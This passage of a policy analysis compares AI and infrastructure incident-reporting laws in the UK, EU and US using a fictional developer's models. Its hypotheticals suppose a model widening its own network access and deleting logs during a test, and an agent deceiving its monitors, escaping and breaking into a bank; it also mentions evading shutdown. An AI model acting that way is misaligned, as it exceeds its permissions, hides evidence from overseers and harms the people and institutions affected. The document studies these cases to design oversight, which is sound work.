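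Once the rules apply, Ofcom should know who operates each large data centre, how much power its equipment can draw, and when it fails or suffers an intrusion. Ofcom will know much less about what the computers are doing, because many operators rent floor space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, and the operators can't see what those servers are running. Ofcom's register also covers only data centres in the UK, and most frontier developers train their models in the United States.

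### NIS2 and the EU's energy reports

The EU's NIS2 directive, its general cybersecurity law for important services, treats data-centre and cloud companies as part of a highly critical sector. The UK Bill partly follows it. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 that had not finished. The separate Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres to report their consumption.

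| | UK Bill | NIS2 | EU energy reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 if only for the owner's use | Data-centre and cloud firms with roughly 50 staff or €10 million in turnover | Data centres of 0.5 megawatts or more |
| A developer's own data centre | Included | Outside the data-centre category | Included |
| Deadline | 24 hours, then 72 hours | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after a month | 15 May each year |
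| Recipient | Ofcom, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre | National authority or cyber response team | National authority or the EU database |
| Main contents | Outages, intrusions and some near misses | Outages and intrusions | Location, operator, power, energy, water and waste heat |

NIS2's recitals exclude data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. The exclusion matters because several frontier developers train models in their own data centres. A cloud company that also develops models, such as Google or Microsoft, is still covered through its cloud business.

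For those companies, NIS2 fills a gap in the American laws. A 2024 EU regulation requires digital providers to treat an incident as significant if it has led, or could lead, to the theft of their trade secrets. Model weights would almost certainly qualify as trade secrets, so a cloud company whose weights were stolen would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours even if nobody was hurt. The directive does not settle whether a company that only develops models counts as a cloud provider. The company could argue that it doesn't, but the authorities might answer that a model is a cloud service if it runs on a shared pool of chips and customers reach it over the internet.

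Of these sources, the energy reports are the best for finding large sites but the slowest. A data centre that opens in January 2026 reports its first year's consumption by 15 May 2027, more than 16 months later. The EU database publishes national totals and keeps figures for individual sites confidential, so outsiders cannot use it to find a training cluster. Officials can see a site's power demand jump from 20 megawatts to 200, but not whether the owner is training a model, answering chatbot queries or storing video.

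Some American electricity rules give earlier notice. A Texas law of June 2025 covers new customers that want at least 75 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 chips at Colossus's ratio. They must tell the grid company whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state and what backup generators they have. Customers can request power years before a site opens. However, the requests go to utilities and energy regulators, often in a property company's name, and AI laboratories file the same information as bitcoin mines.

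### Critical third parties in finance

Financial regulators start with the firms that use AI rather than the data centres that run it. Even if each bank chooses its supplier sensibly, the sector can end up dependent on one company. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's discussion paper *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) treats shared dependence on a few suppliers as one of the main ways AI could spread disruption between financial firms.

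The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers must keep a register of its technology service contracts, including important subcontractors. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities combine the registers and look for suppliers that many firms depend on. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it.

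In November 2025 the authorities published their first list of 19 critical suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and the data-centre company Equinix. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. A lead supervisor can require a company on the list to hand over documents, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A company that withholds information or blocks an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is about €274,000 a day, or roughly €50 million over six months. Supervisors can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using that supplier.

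In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other financial regulators advise on which suppliers to designate and would supervise them once designated. A designated supplier would have to map the resources and subcontractors behind its important services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and customers. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

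### Whether a frontier developer would qualify

Larkmoor, the invented developer, could become a critical supplier under DORA if enough banks used its public model, L-8. To pass the first stage of the EU test, a supplier must, broadly, serve at least 10 percent of the firms in a category, such as banks, and those firms must hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets. A firm's use of the supplier counts only if it supports critical or important functions.

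Suppose the category contains 400 banks and 100 of them use Larkmoor's L-8. Eighty use it to summarise meetings and draft letters, and 20 use it to screen payments for fraud. Only 5 percent of the banks therefore use L-8 in a function that counts, so Larkmoor fails the test. A year later, 60 banks, or 15 percent, use it for fraud screening and hold 35 percent of the assets, so Larkmoor passes.

Larkmoor would then argue that banks could replace L-8, since a bank can send its queries to a competitor's model within a day. The supervisors could reply that another model will flag different payments, so each bank would have to repeat its tests before trusting the results. If L-8 fails everywhere at once, a rival may have enough spare chips for one new bank but not for 60. On balance, a developer with that many customers in fraud screening would probably meet the EU's criteria. The British test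 has no percentages, but the Treasury could reach the same result if a failure of L-8 might halt payments on a large scale.

How the banks get access to the model affects what supervisors see. Many companies use AI models through a cloud provider, so a bank's contract may be with Microsoft or Amazon rather than Larkmoor. DORA counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, so Larkmoor could qualify for designation without a direct contract with any bank. If the banks instead downloaded the model's weights and ran it on their own servers, Larkmoor would not be supplying a continuing service. Supervisors would then have no supplier to designate, even though all 60 banks might share the same flaw.

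The registers are built from contracts, so they also omit whatever employees use without permission. In interviews with Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, managers at 26 of 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators described unsanctioned AI use as widespread. Those operators aren't banks, and the managers reported no such use in safety-critical systems.

If Larkmoor were designated, its supervisors would learn which banks depended on L-8 and for what, where it ran, how often it failed and what Larkmoor planned to do in a crisis. They could reasonably ask how Larkmoor tests a new version before replacing the one banks rely on. Their authority over L-9, the model Larkmoor uses only internally, would be weaker. If L-9 wrote code for the service that banks use, a supervisor could treat it as a risk to that service. If L-9 only did research, Larkmoor could say that the model had nothing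 to do with finance.

### Designating developers directly

A legislature could avoid these arguments by naming frontier developers in the law. Several members of the House of Lords have tried this. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to the UK Bill that would add AI products and services to the list of regulated digital services, which includes search engines and cloud computing. She called it a probing amendment, meant to make ministers explain whether the Bill already covers large language models and chatbots. She also wanted the AI Security Institute to be able to bring a company below the usual size threshold under the regulations if its service posed a disproportionate risk.

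Her most ambitious amendment would have required developers to show that covered AI products could not cross certain "red lines", such as evading shutdown or attacking infrastructure on their own. The institute would have had to approve each product before its release in Britain. This would have amounted to licensing, which goes well beyond supervising an essential supplier. No developer could have proved that it met the standard, since a test can miss an ability.

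The Bill may reach some developers without naming them. It lets regulators designate a "critical supplier" to an essential service, and Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* lists these suppliers among the groups the Bill would regulate directly. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a committee that size is an imperfect measure of risk and that this power could bring in smaller companies, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI UK objected, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that a company could become a critical supplier without any matching baseline duties. The objection is accurate about the Bill's text, which leaves ministers to set those duties later.

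Each sector's regulator would also decide for itself which suppliers to designate. The energy regulator might find L-8 not quite important enough to designate, and the health and water regulators might separately conclude the same, even though the country depended on it heavily. An amendment in another UK Parliament list would replace these regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience. That office could add up the dependence across sectors, but it would have to rebuild the specialist knowledge the regulators now have.

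After the summer's breakouts, the government itself moved towards covering developers. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. He said ministers were considering how the Bill could cover loss of control and near-miss reporting. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed regulations and an industry consultation would follow.

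Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the amendment's breadth. She reads it as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and order them to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. She also objects that ministers introduced it at the last stage for substantive changes, which left perhaps one day for debate. Her larger worry is that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and needs quick access to American and Chinese models, partly to find holes in its own software before attackers do. Narayan's statement supports her on that need, as AI helped find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments in two government pilots.

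Smith cites research by GovAI, a policy institute, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures are weaker evidence against the amendment than they look, because Britain had no frontier AI law when companies held back those releases, so other rules or commercial choices must explain the 7 percent. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to what an AI law might add, though it could also have other causes. Smith also suggests that a developer could become a critical supplier because an energy company uses its model, but the regulator would also have to find that an incident at the supplier could disrupt the essential service, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

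Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron also proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order and rehearse using it. The government rejected a "kill switch" in September, arguing that blocking a model in Britain achieves little if it remains available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC. That is a reasonable argument against relying on a shutdown, at least for a model that foreign data centres can run. It is a weak argument against a duty to report, because a warning from a developer in California would help British officials even if they could not switch off the model.

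### Protecting others from the supplier

The most serious objection to all three approaches is that they protect the supplier, whereas frontier AI laws exist because the supplier's product may endanger everyone else. Resilience law is designed to keep a supplier running despite criminals, storms or its own mistakes. But a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen while running normally on secure servers, with no outage to report.

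The objection is right about misuse, but it separates harm to the company from harm to outsiders too sharply. NIS2 already counts an incident as significant if it could cause considerable damage to other people, not only to the company. Many dangers to outsiders also begin with a failure of the developer's own security. A thief must take the weights before misusing them, and an agent usually must get past its developer's controls before it can harm anyone else. The table applies the UK Bill's data-centre reporting rule, as it stood in August, to Larkmoor's three earlier incidents and one new case. It assumes that Parliament had extended the rule to developers and that each security failure was significant.

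| Incident | California, New York and Illinois | Data-centre rule applied to Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor steals L-8's weights, nobody hurt | No report | First notice within 24 hours |
| L-8 widens its own network access and deletes the logs during a coding test | Report only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | First notice within 24 hours, because the model compromised Larkmoor's systems |
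| L-8 misreads sensor data and cuts off a city's power, and one man dies | Report only if the error counts as loss of control | Probably none from Larkmoor, whose own systems worked |
| L-8 gives a user expert help with a pathogen, no attack yet | No report | No report |

The infrastructure rule handles the first two incidents better because it doesn't require anyone to forecast a catastrophe. Larkmoor's security staff would check whether anyone or anything had compromised its systems, as they do every day. The rule does nothing about the pathogen, and it works only if Larkmoor treats L-8's behaviour as a security failure rather than a disappointing test result.

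A security duty could also let regulators inspect part of a company's internal deployment. Infrastructure regulators already ask how a company guards against a disloyal employee with access to important systems. L-9 has similar access and works faster, so an inspector could ask which systems it can change, who reviews its work and how staff would cut it off. These are many of the questions that Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer. The answers would show how well Larkmoor contained L-9, but very little about what L-9 could do if it got out.

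The July breach shows that useful incident reporting depends on the company understanding its own incident. If a rule like the UK's had covered OpenAI and counted the 5 July overload of its internal service as significant, OpenAI would have had to file a first notice by 6 July and a fuller report by 8 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Both reports would probably have described an overloaded service that engineers had repaired, because that was all the security staff understood at the time.

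## Reports from power, water, finance and health operators that use AI

Larkmoor, the invented developer, knows how its public model L-8 behaved in tests, but not what its customers have connected to it. The utility whose L-8 agent misread sensor data and cut off power to 200,000 homes, here called Eastmere Power, bought the agent from a software vendor that reaches L-8 through a cloud provider. Larkmoor sees the agent as one stream of queries among millions. Eastmere knows that the agent can open 40 circuit breakers, that all its readings come from one sensor network, and that engineers need 20 minutes to take over by hand.

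### What operators can see

The most important of these facts is what the agent may do without asking anyone. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four ways to divide control between people and AI in critical infrastructure:

- The AI acts alone within preset limits. This suits jobs such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, for which people are too slow.
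- The AI acts while a person watches and can override it, as in routine operation.
- The AI must wait for a person's approval, as when a utility restores service after a failure.
- People set the goals and limits and make the strategic decisions, as in a large-scale crisis.

L-8 could work under any of these arrangements with the same test scores, but a misread sensor might cause a blackout under one arrangement and only a rejected suggestion under another.

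Operators don't always know which AI model they are using. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) reports that many banks can't say what software their IT provider runs, and in one survey only 58 percent of community and midsize banks had the right to audit that provider. A utility that buys AI through a vendor may be no better informed. Eastmere could use a "grid assistant" for a year without learning that it ran on L-8, or that the vendor had switched to a newer version the week before the blackout.

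### Europe's rules for infrastructure, now due in December 2027

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules for AI systems in these sectors, but they do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 came into force a week earlier and postponed them, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists critical infrastructure among the uses whose rules now start on 2 December 2027. The delay was meant to leave time to finish technical standards and set up national authorities.

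The rules will cover AI systems intended as "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that these are components whose failure could endanger people or property and seriously disrupt operations. Suppliers will have to document these systems, make them robust, monitor them after sale and design them so that people can oversee them.

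It is unclear whether Eastmere's agent would count as a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need to function. A program that monitors water pressure and raises an alarm fits this description. Eastmere could argue that its agent does not, because the agent runs the grid every day and the grid depends on it. An official could answer that engineers ran the grid by hand before they had the agent, and that a recital cannot override the Act's articles. The official has the better argument, and it would be odd if a utility could reduce its duties by depending more heavily on AI.

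If the agent does count, Article 26 requires Eastmere to report a serious incident immediately to the agent's provider, and then to the national authority. Article 73 requires the provider to report to that authority too, by the same deadlines that the EU code sets for developers to report disrupted infrastructure and deaths. The authority must notify the European Commission, which oversees frontier developers. None of the other operator rules discussed here would bring a report of a power system failure to the Commission.

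But the provider may not be the developer. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system. If Eastmere's own engineers had connected L-8 to the breakers, Eastmere would have to file the report, and Larkmoor might learn of the blackout from the news. Article 73 reduces the reporting duty for providers that already report under an equivalent EU law, so Eastmere might avoid reporting the blackout under the AI Act. It could claim that the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which covers electricity companies, is equivalent.

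The July amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed the expansion for systems that a company builds on its own model. If Larkmoor itself sold the grid agent, the AI Office, which oversees Larkmoor's models, might therefore supervise the agent too.

The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, until someone significantly changes their design. A utility that installs an agent in November 2027 could run it for years before the reporting duty applies.

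### The US cyber incident rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Once a final rule takes effect, operators must report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

CISA proposed the rule in April 2024. It would cover organisations in critical sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, plus smaller ones that meet a test for their sector, such as water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. CISA estimated the total at about 316,000. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and then aimed for September 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay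 to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. Its scope may have shrunk, since many comments on the proposal asked for that. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

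For AI failures, the law's definition of a cyber incident matters more than its deadlines. The definition covers events that jeopardise information or an information system "without lawful authority". Eastmere had authorised its agent to open breakers, so when the agent opened the wrong ones without anyone breaking in, Eastmere could reasonably conclude that it had no cyber incident to report. The answer would change if an attacker had fed the agent false readings, and might change if the agent had given itself access to breakers outside its permissions. Eastmere's engineers may need days to find out which of these happened, and the 72-hour reporting period doesn't start until they have some reason to suspect tampering.

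CISA released a new voluntary reporting form on 9 November. Mascellino lists the form's incident types as malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. A mistake by an authorised AI agent fits none of these types well.

Each additional report also adds to an operator's burden. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that a single cyber incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. If that effort succeeds, utilities will have more time for repairs and less reason to see any new question about AI as excessive paperwork.

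### Montana's law and the Homeland Security framework

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict computing, but it also requires organisations that deploy AI to control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk-management policy. The policy must consider a recognised standard, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law. The legislature had no regular session in 2026, so its first regular chance to revise the requirement will be in January 2027.

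The Montana law requires the operator to write a policy after it deploys an AI system, but not to send that policy to anyone. A lawyer or investigator could ask to see the policy after a blackout and check whether it dealt with bad sensor data. Until then, state officials would not know from this law which utilities used AI to control any of their operations.

The Department of Homeland Security's framework of November 2024 is wider and entirely voluntary. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It recommends that operators account for AI in their cybersecurity, be open about how they use it, monitor its performance and share the results with developers and researchers. The last recommendation directly addresses the gap between Eastmere and Larkmoor. But the framework sets no deadline or format, and Eastmere's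 lawyers might advise against volunteering an account of its mistake to a supplier it may later sue. The department wrote the framework with an advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2025, the new administration ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees.

### Banks and hospitals

Financial regulators have gone furthest because they already examine how firms depend on technology. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) requires the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to assess their cyber risks every year and whenever a change in business or technology materially alters those risks. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026) reports that a letter DFS sent these firms about the assessments on 10 September 2026 lists frontier AI models among the developments that may require an update.

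The letter creates no new rules, but WilmerHale expects examiners to use it as their standard. It builds on two letters from May that told firms to check whether their defences were still adequate now that frontier models can help find security holes faster, as described in Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). A bank that uses no AI may therefore have to reassess its risks when a developer releases a powerful model, because criminals may use it.

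When a firm adopts AI itself, it should examine how the tool changes its exposure to attack, its data risks, who has access to what, and its reliance on outside vendors. *New York tells financial firms to update cyber risk assessments* (2026) adds that a firm should find out whether several of its critical functions depend on the same cloud provider, software platform or other shared service. A bank that uses L-8 for fraud screening, customer service and loan decisions should find that shared dependence this way. The EU's registers of suppliers are meant to show whether 60 other banks also rely on L-8, which one bank's assessment can't show.

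These assessments stay with the firm unless DFS asks for them, so they are not an early warning by themselves. Banks must, however, tell federal regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape notes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026). The federal rule defines an incident by the harm to a bank's systems and does not require an attacker. If L-8 wrongly blocked most of a bank's payments for an afternoon, the bank would probably have to report it, but the rule prescribes no form, and the bank could describe the event as a software fault without mentioning AI. A utility could argue that a comparable mistake fell outside CIRCIA.

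Supervisors disagree about how closely to examine AI agents. In 2026, federal banking agencies excluded agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). State examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, now have questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI, which Pape describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). An examiner who visits a bank can learn things that no incident form would contain, such as whether staff ever overrule the fraud screen. Regulators internationally are also increasing their scrutiny, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

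New York has a unique advantage because DFS both supervises banks and houses DIGIT, the office that will administer the state's frontier AI law. If three banks reported trouble with L-8, the reports would only need to pass from one part of the department to another. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that DFS is also asking about AI agents that deal with consumers, including those that AI developers deploy.

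Hospitals report more directly to manufacturers. In the United States, a hospital that learns that a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death must report it to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within ten working days. This duty covers AI only if the software counts as a medical device. A general-purpose model that summarises patients' notes may not, even if a doctor relies on a summary that leaves out an allergy. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will also start late, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

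### One blackout, seven rules

Suppose Eastmere is in New York State and the blackout starts at 6 p.m. on a day in January 2027, again causing one death. The table also shows what would happen under the Montana and EU rules if Eastmere were in either of those places instead.

| Rule | Who must report, and when | Would the report show that AI was involved? | Would it reach an office that oversees Larkmoor? |
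|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department outage form | Eastmere, within 6 hours, or 1 hour for the largest losses | Only if Eastmere volunteers it | No |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Probably nobody, unless someone tampered with the agent | Only if Eastmere describes it | Not directly |
| Montana's law | Nobody | No report | No |
| Homeland Security framework | Nobody, though Eastmere should share results with Larkmoor | Yes, if Eastmere shares them | No |
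| New York's RAISE Act | Larkmoor, within 72 hours, if the error counts as loss of control | Yes | Yes, DIGIT |
| NIS2 in the EU | Eastmere, within 24 hours, with more detail later | Perhaps, in the account of the cause | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The agent's provider, within 10 days for the death, or 2 if the disruption counts as irreversible | Yes | Yes, the Commission, through the national authority |

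The Energy Department's form is the only one in the table that Eastmere would certainly have to file in New York. Utilities have six hours to report a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers that lasts at least an hour. They have one hour to report an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts or more that lasts 15 minutes. An average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so 200,000 homes would draw 240 megawatts, but on a cold evening they could easily draw 400. Eastmere's engineers would then have an hour to decide whether a loss initiated by the utility's own software counts as "uncontrolled."

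Recent versions of the form list causes such as weather, equipment failure, cyber events and "operator action", but have no box for AI. An engineer reporting an AI failure would probably choose "operator action" or "unknown". Either answer would be honest, but anyone who later searched the reports for AI failures would miss the incident.

The easiest improvement would be to add a question to the forms that operators already complete, about whether an AI system took or recommended the action that caused the event and, if so, which model and version. Eastmere may not know within an hour, so the question would fit better in the final report that the Energy Department also collects within 72 hours. It should cover only the action that caused the event, not whether the operator uses AI somewhere. This would address the objection that operators would tick the box every time because AI will soon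 be part of most industrial software.

Even a perfect form would not help Larkmoor's other customers if it stayed at the Energy Department. If L-8 misreads a certain kind of faulty sensor, every utility with the same agent is at risk that night, and someone would have to know which utilities use it in order to warn them.

### Registers of AI use

A register of AI use in critical systems would let the regulator look up which operators use a particular model. Operators would list each AI system that can affect an essential service. Suppose a country has 3,000 electric utilities, and 140 of them use a model called L-8 for network control. If officials needed to issue a warning about L-8, they could telephone those 140 instead of alerting all 3,000, many of which could not say whether the warning applied to them.

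The EU AI Act already contains part of this idea. Article 49 requires providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure to register them nationally, outside the public EU database. The national registers will list products but not the utilities that use them, so an official could learn that a grid agent was on sale in France without learning who had bought it.

A useful entry could be short. Eastmere's would give the product and the model inside it, the equipment the agent can operate, which of Sharma and Pursiainen's four arrangements applies, how long engineers need to take over, and a contact who answers at night. Eastmere would update the entry whenever the model or the permissions changed, because a vendor may replace a model several times a year and an annual update would be too slow.

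US federal agencies are legally required to publish inventories of how they use AI. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office found that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but that 15 of the inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate entries. This is discouraging for a register of infrastructure operators, because those agencies had far more staff than a typical water company. A register with errors could still help officials find most users of a faulty model, but a missing entry would not prove that an operator was safe.

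The register would need the same protection as developers' confidential reports, because it would show attackers which utilities let AI operate equipment and how long each utility would need to regain control.

### Tools that nobody approved

A register of AI use, like the financial registers, would miss the tools that staff use without permission. In the Australian interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, one manager estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people used such tools. The only organisation that reported no such use had blocked the tools early. Employees mostly used chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and get help with code. Some had uploaded engineering drawings, and one organisation's monitoring software recorded more than 1,300 data-protection alerts in a month.

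This is less of a problem for a register of systems that control equipment, because the managers reported no unapproved agents. But they could report only what they had noticed, and some of what they described could lead to control systems. Administrators with wide permissions could install whatever they liked. Vendors were also switching on AI features in software the operator had already approved, leaving security teams to catch up. A utility could therefore file an accurate entry in March and have an unlisted AI feature in the same product by April. Vendors should have to tell customers before switching on such a feature, and a regulator could require contracts to include that term.

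A strict penalty for unlisted AI use could be counterproductive. Several managers warned that bans push employees onto personal phones, where the company can't monitor their use. It would be better to penalise operators for failing to register agents that can control equipment, and to address chatbot use through training and approved alternatives.

### The burden on small utilities

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four in five serve 3,300 people or fewer. Some have only one or two employees. CIRCIA's proposed threshold would exempt most of these systems. A register could use the same threshold, but small utilities are the most likely to rely on a vendor's AI because they can't afford an engineer on every shift. If hundreds of them bought the same product, a single fault could affect them all at once.

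Vendors could report most of this information instead. If 10,000 small utilities each spent five hours a year on their entries, the total would be 50,000 hours. If 40 vendors supplied those utilities' systems and each spent 100 hours listing its customers and the model in each product, the total would be 4,000 hours. The vendors' lists would probably also be more accurate, since a vendor knows which model it uses. But a vendor may not know what a particular utility allows the AI to do, so each utility would still have to report whether the AI can operate equipment without a person's approval and whether staff could run the plant for a day without the AI.

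## Sharing reports between states, Washington and other governments

OpenAI reported the July breach of Hugging Face to the European Commission, but in California, the company's home state, Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. No law required the Commission to send California a copy. Most reporting laws do not require the office that receives a report to pass it on, so another government sees it only if that office has the power to share it and chooses to.

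Suppose that a fictional developer, Larkmoor, has a public model called L-8. In February 2027, an agent running on L-8 deceives its monitors during a coding test, gets onto the internet and breaks into a New York bank, where it stops payments for an afternoon. Suppose also that the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, so the state laws apply.

| Office | Who reports, and when | What the office learns | What it may not learn |
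|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, DIGIT and Illinois's emergency agency | Larkmoor, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the others | L-8 deceived its developer and escaped | What happened inside the bank |
| EU AI Office | Larkmoor, within 5 days | The chain of events, as far as Larkmoor knows it | What happened inside the bank |
| Federal bank regulator | The bank, within 36 hours | Payments stopped | That the intruder was an AI agent |
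| CISA, once the CIRCIA rule takes effect | The bank, within 72 hours | Someone broke in, and how | Whose agent it was |

An official who had both Larkmoor's report and the bank's could probably match them by date. CIRCIA will help with the bank's reports by requiring federal agencies that receive a cyber incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. No similar rule requires the state offices, the AI Office and CISA to share reports with one another.

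### What state offices may pass on

Under the text that CounselStack reproduces, Cal OES and California's attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The list does not mention other states or foreign governments. "Appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own agencies, though Cal OES could argue that DIGIT is a state agency too. Before sharing anything, California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

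New York's rule is much broader. The RAISE Act amendment published by the New York State Senate gives DIGIT discretion to send incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal use to "other governmental entities". That phrase clearly covers Cal OES and CISA, and perhaps the AI Office in Brussels. DIGIT could tell California about Larkmoor's internal model L-9, but California might be unable to share similar information with New York.

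Public-records law can discourage this sharing without forbidding it. New York exempts the reports from its own records law, even after DIGIT forwards them, but it cannot change the records law of the state that receives them. If DIGIT sent Larkmoor's report to an agency in Texas, a journalist could request it from that agency, which would need an exemption under Texas law to withhold it. California's exemption might not cover a copy from DIGIT, because it applies to incident reports submitted to Cal OES under SB 53, and DIGIT would be sending the copy under New York law. Trade-secret exemptions might still apply, but a cautious official would want to confirm that before sending anything.

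### A platform that bank regulators already use

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing financial-regulatory platform. (Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, is a different person.) The argument starts from the risks of unreleased models, so DIGIT's quarterly summaries are the most useful reports to share.

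The obvious candidate for such a platform is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), where mortgage lenders and other non-bank financial firms apply for and renew state licences. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors owns and runs it on behalf of state regulators, according to its *Nonbank Licensing and Examination*. NMLS already carries confidential reports between states. NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing* describes one from money-services businesses (MSBs), such as money transmitters, that every state regulator can read, while the public gets only totals that identify no company.

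The federal SAFE Mortgage Licensing Act of 2008 is the legal basis for this sharing. Under the section reproduced in GovInfo's *Confidentiality of information*, material keeps its existing privacy protection when it enters the system, and regulators can share it without losing that protection. The statute also overrides conflicting state open-records laws. PolicyRisk's *Confidentiality of Information* adds that nobody can obtain the material by subpoena or use it as evidence in a private lawsuit. For a developer worried about leaks through another state's records law, this is better protection than DIGIT could promise by itself.

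However, the statute allows this sharing only among officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. DIGIT probably qualifies because it belongs to New York's Department of Financial Services, but Cal OES and Illinois's emergency agency do not. New York could send a summary about L-9 to California's bank examiners, but the examiners might not be able to share it with the office that administers SB 53.

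A court might also doubt that Congress meant to protect a report on a model's sabotage tests, although the section covers "any information or material" in the system. New York's own rules are a smaller obstacle, since Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* includes a rule on using NMLS outside the mortgage business. Congress could pass a short amendment adding state AI offices to the list of permitted readers, but the plan would then need new legislation after all.

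For now, NMLS would be most useful for warning financial regulators about a model that many of their banks use. DIGIT and Cal OES could arrange other exchanges by written agreement, though they would have to settle the records question themselves.

### When a federal report satisfies state law

SB 53 also lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's. Cal OES must first adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Larkmoor would then tell Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard would then violate state law. Cal OES must withdraw its approval if the federal standard stops meeting these conditions.

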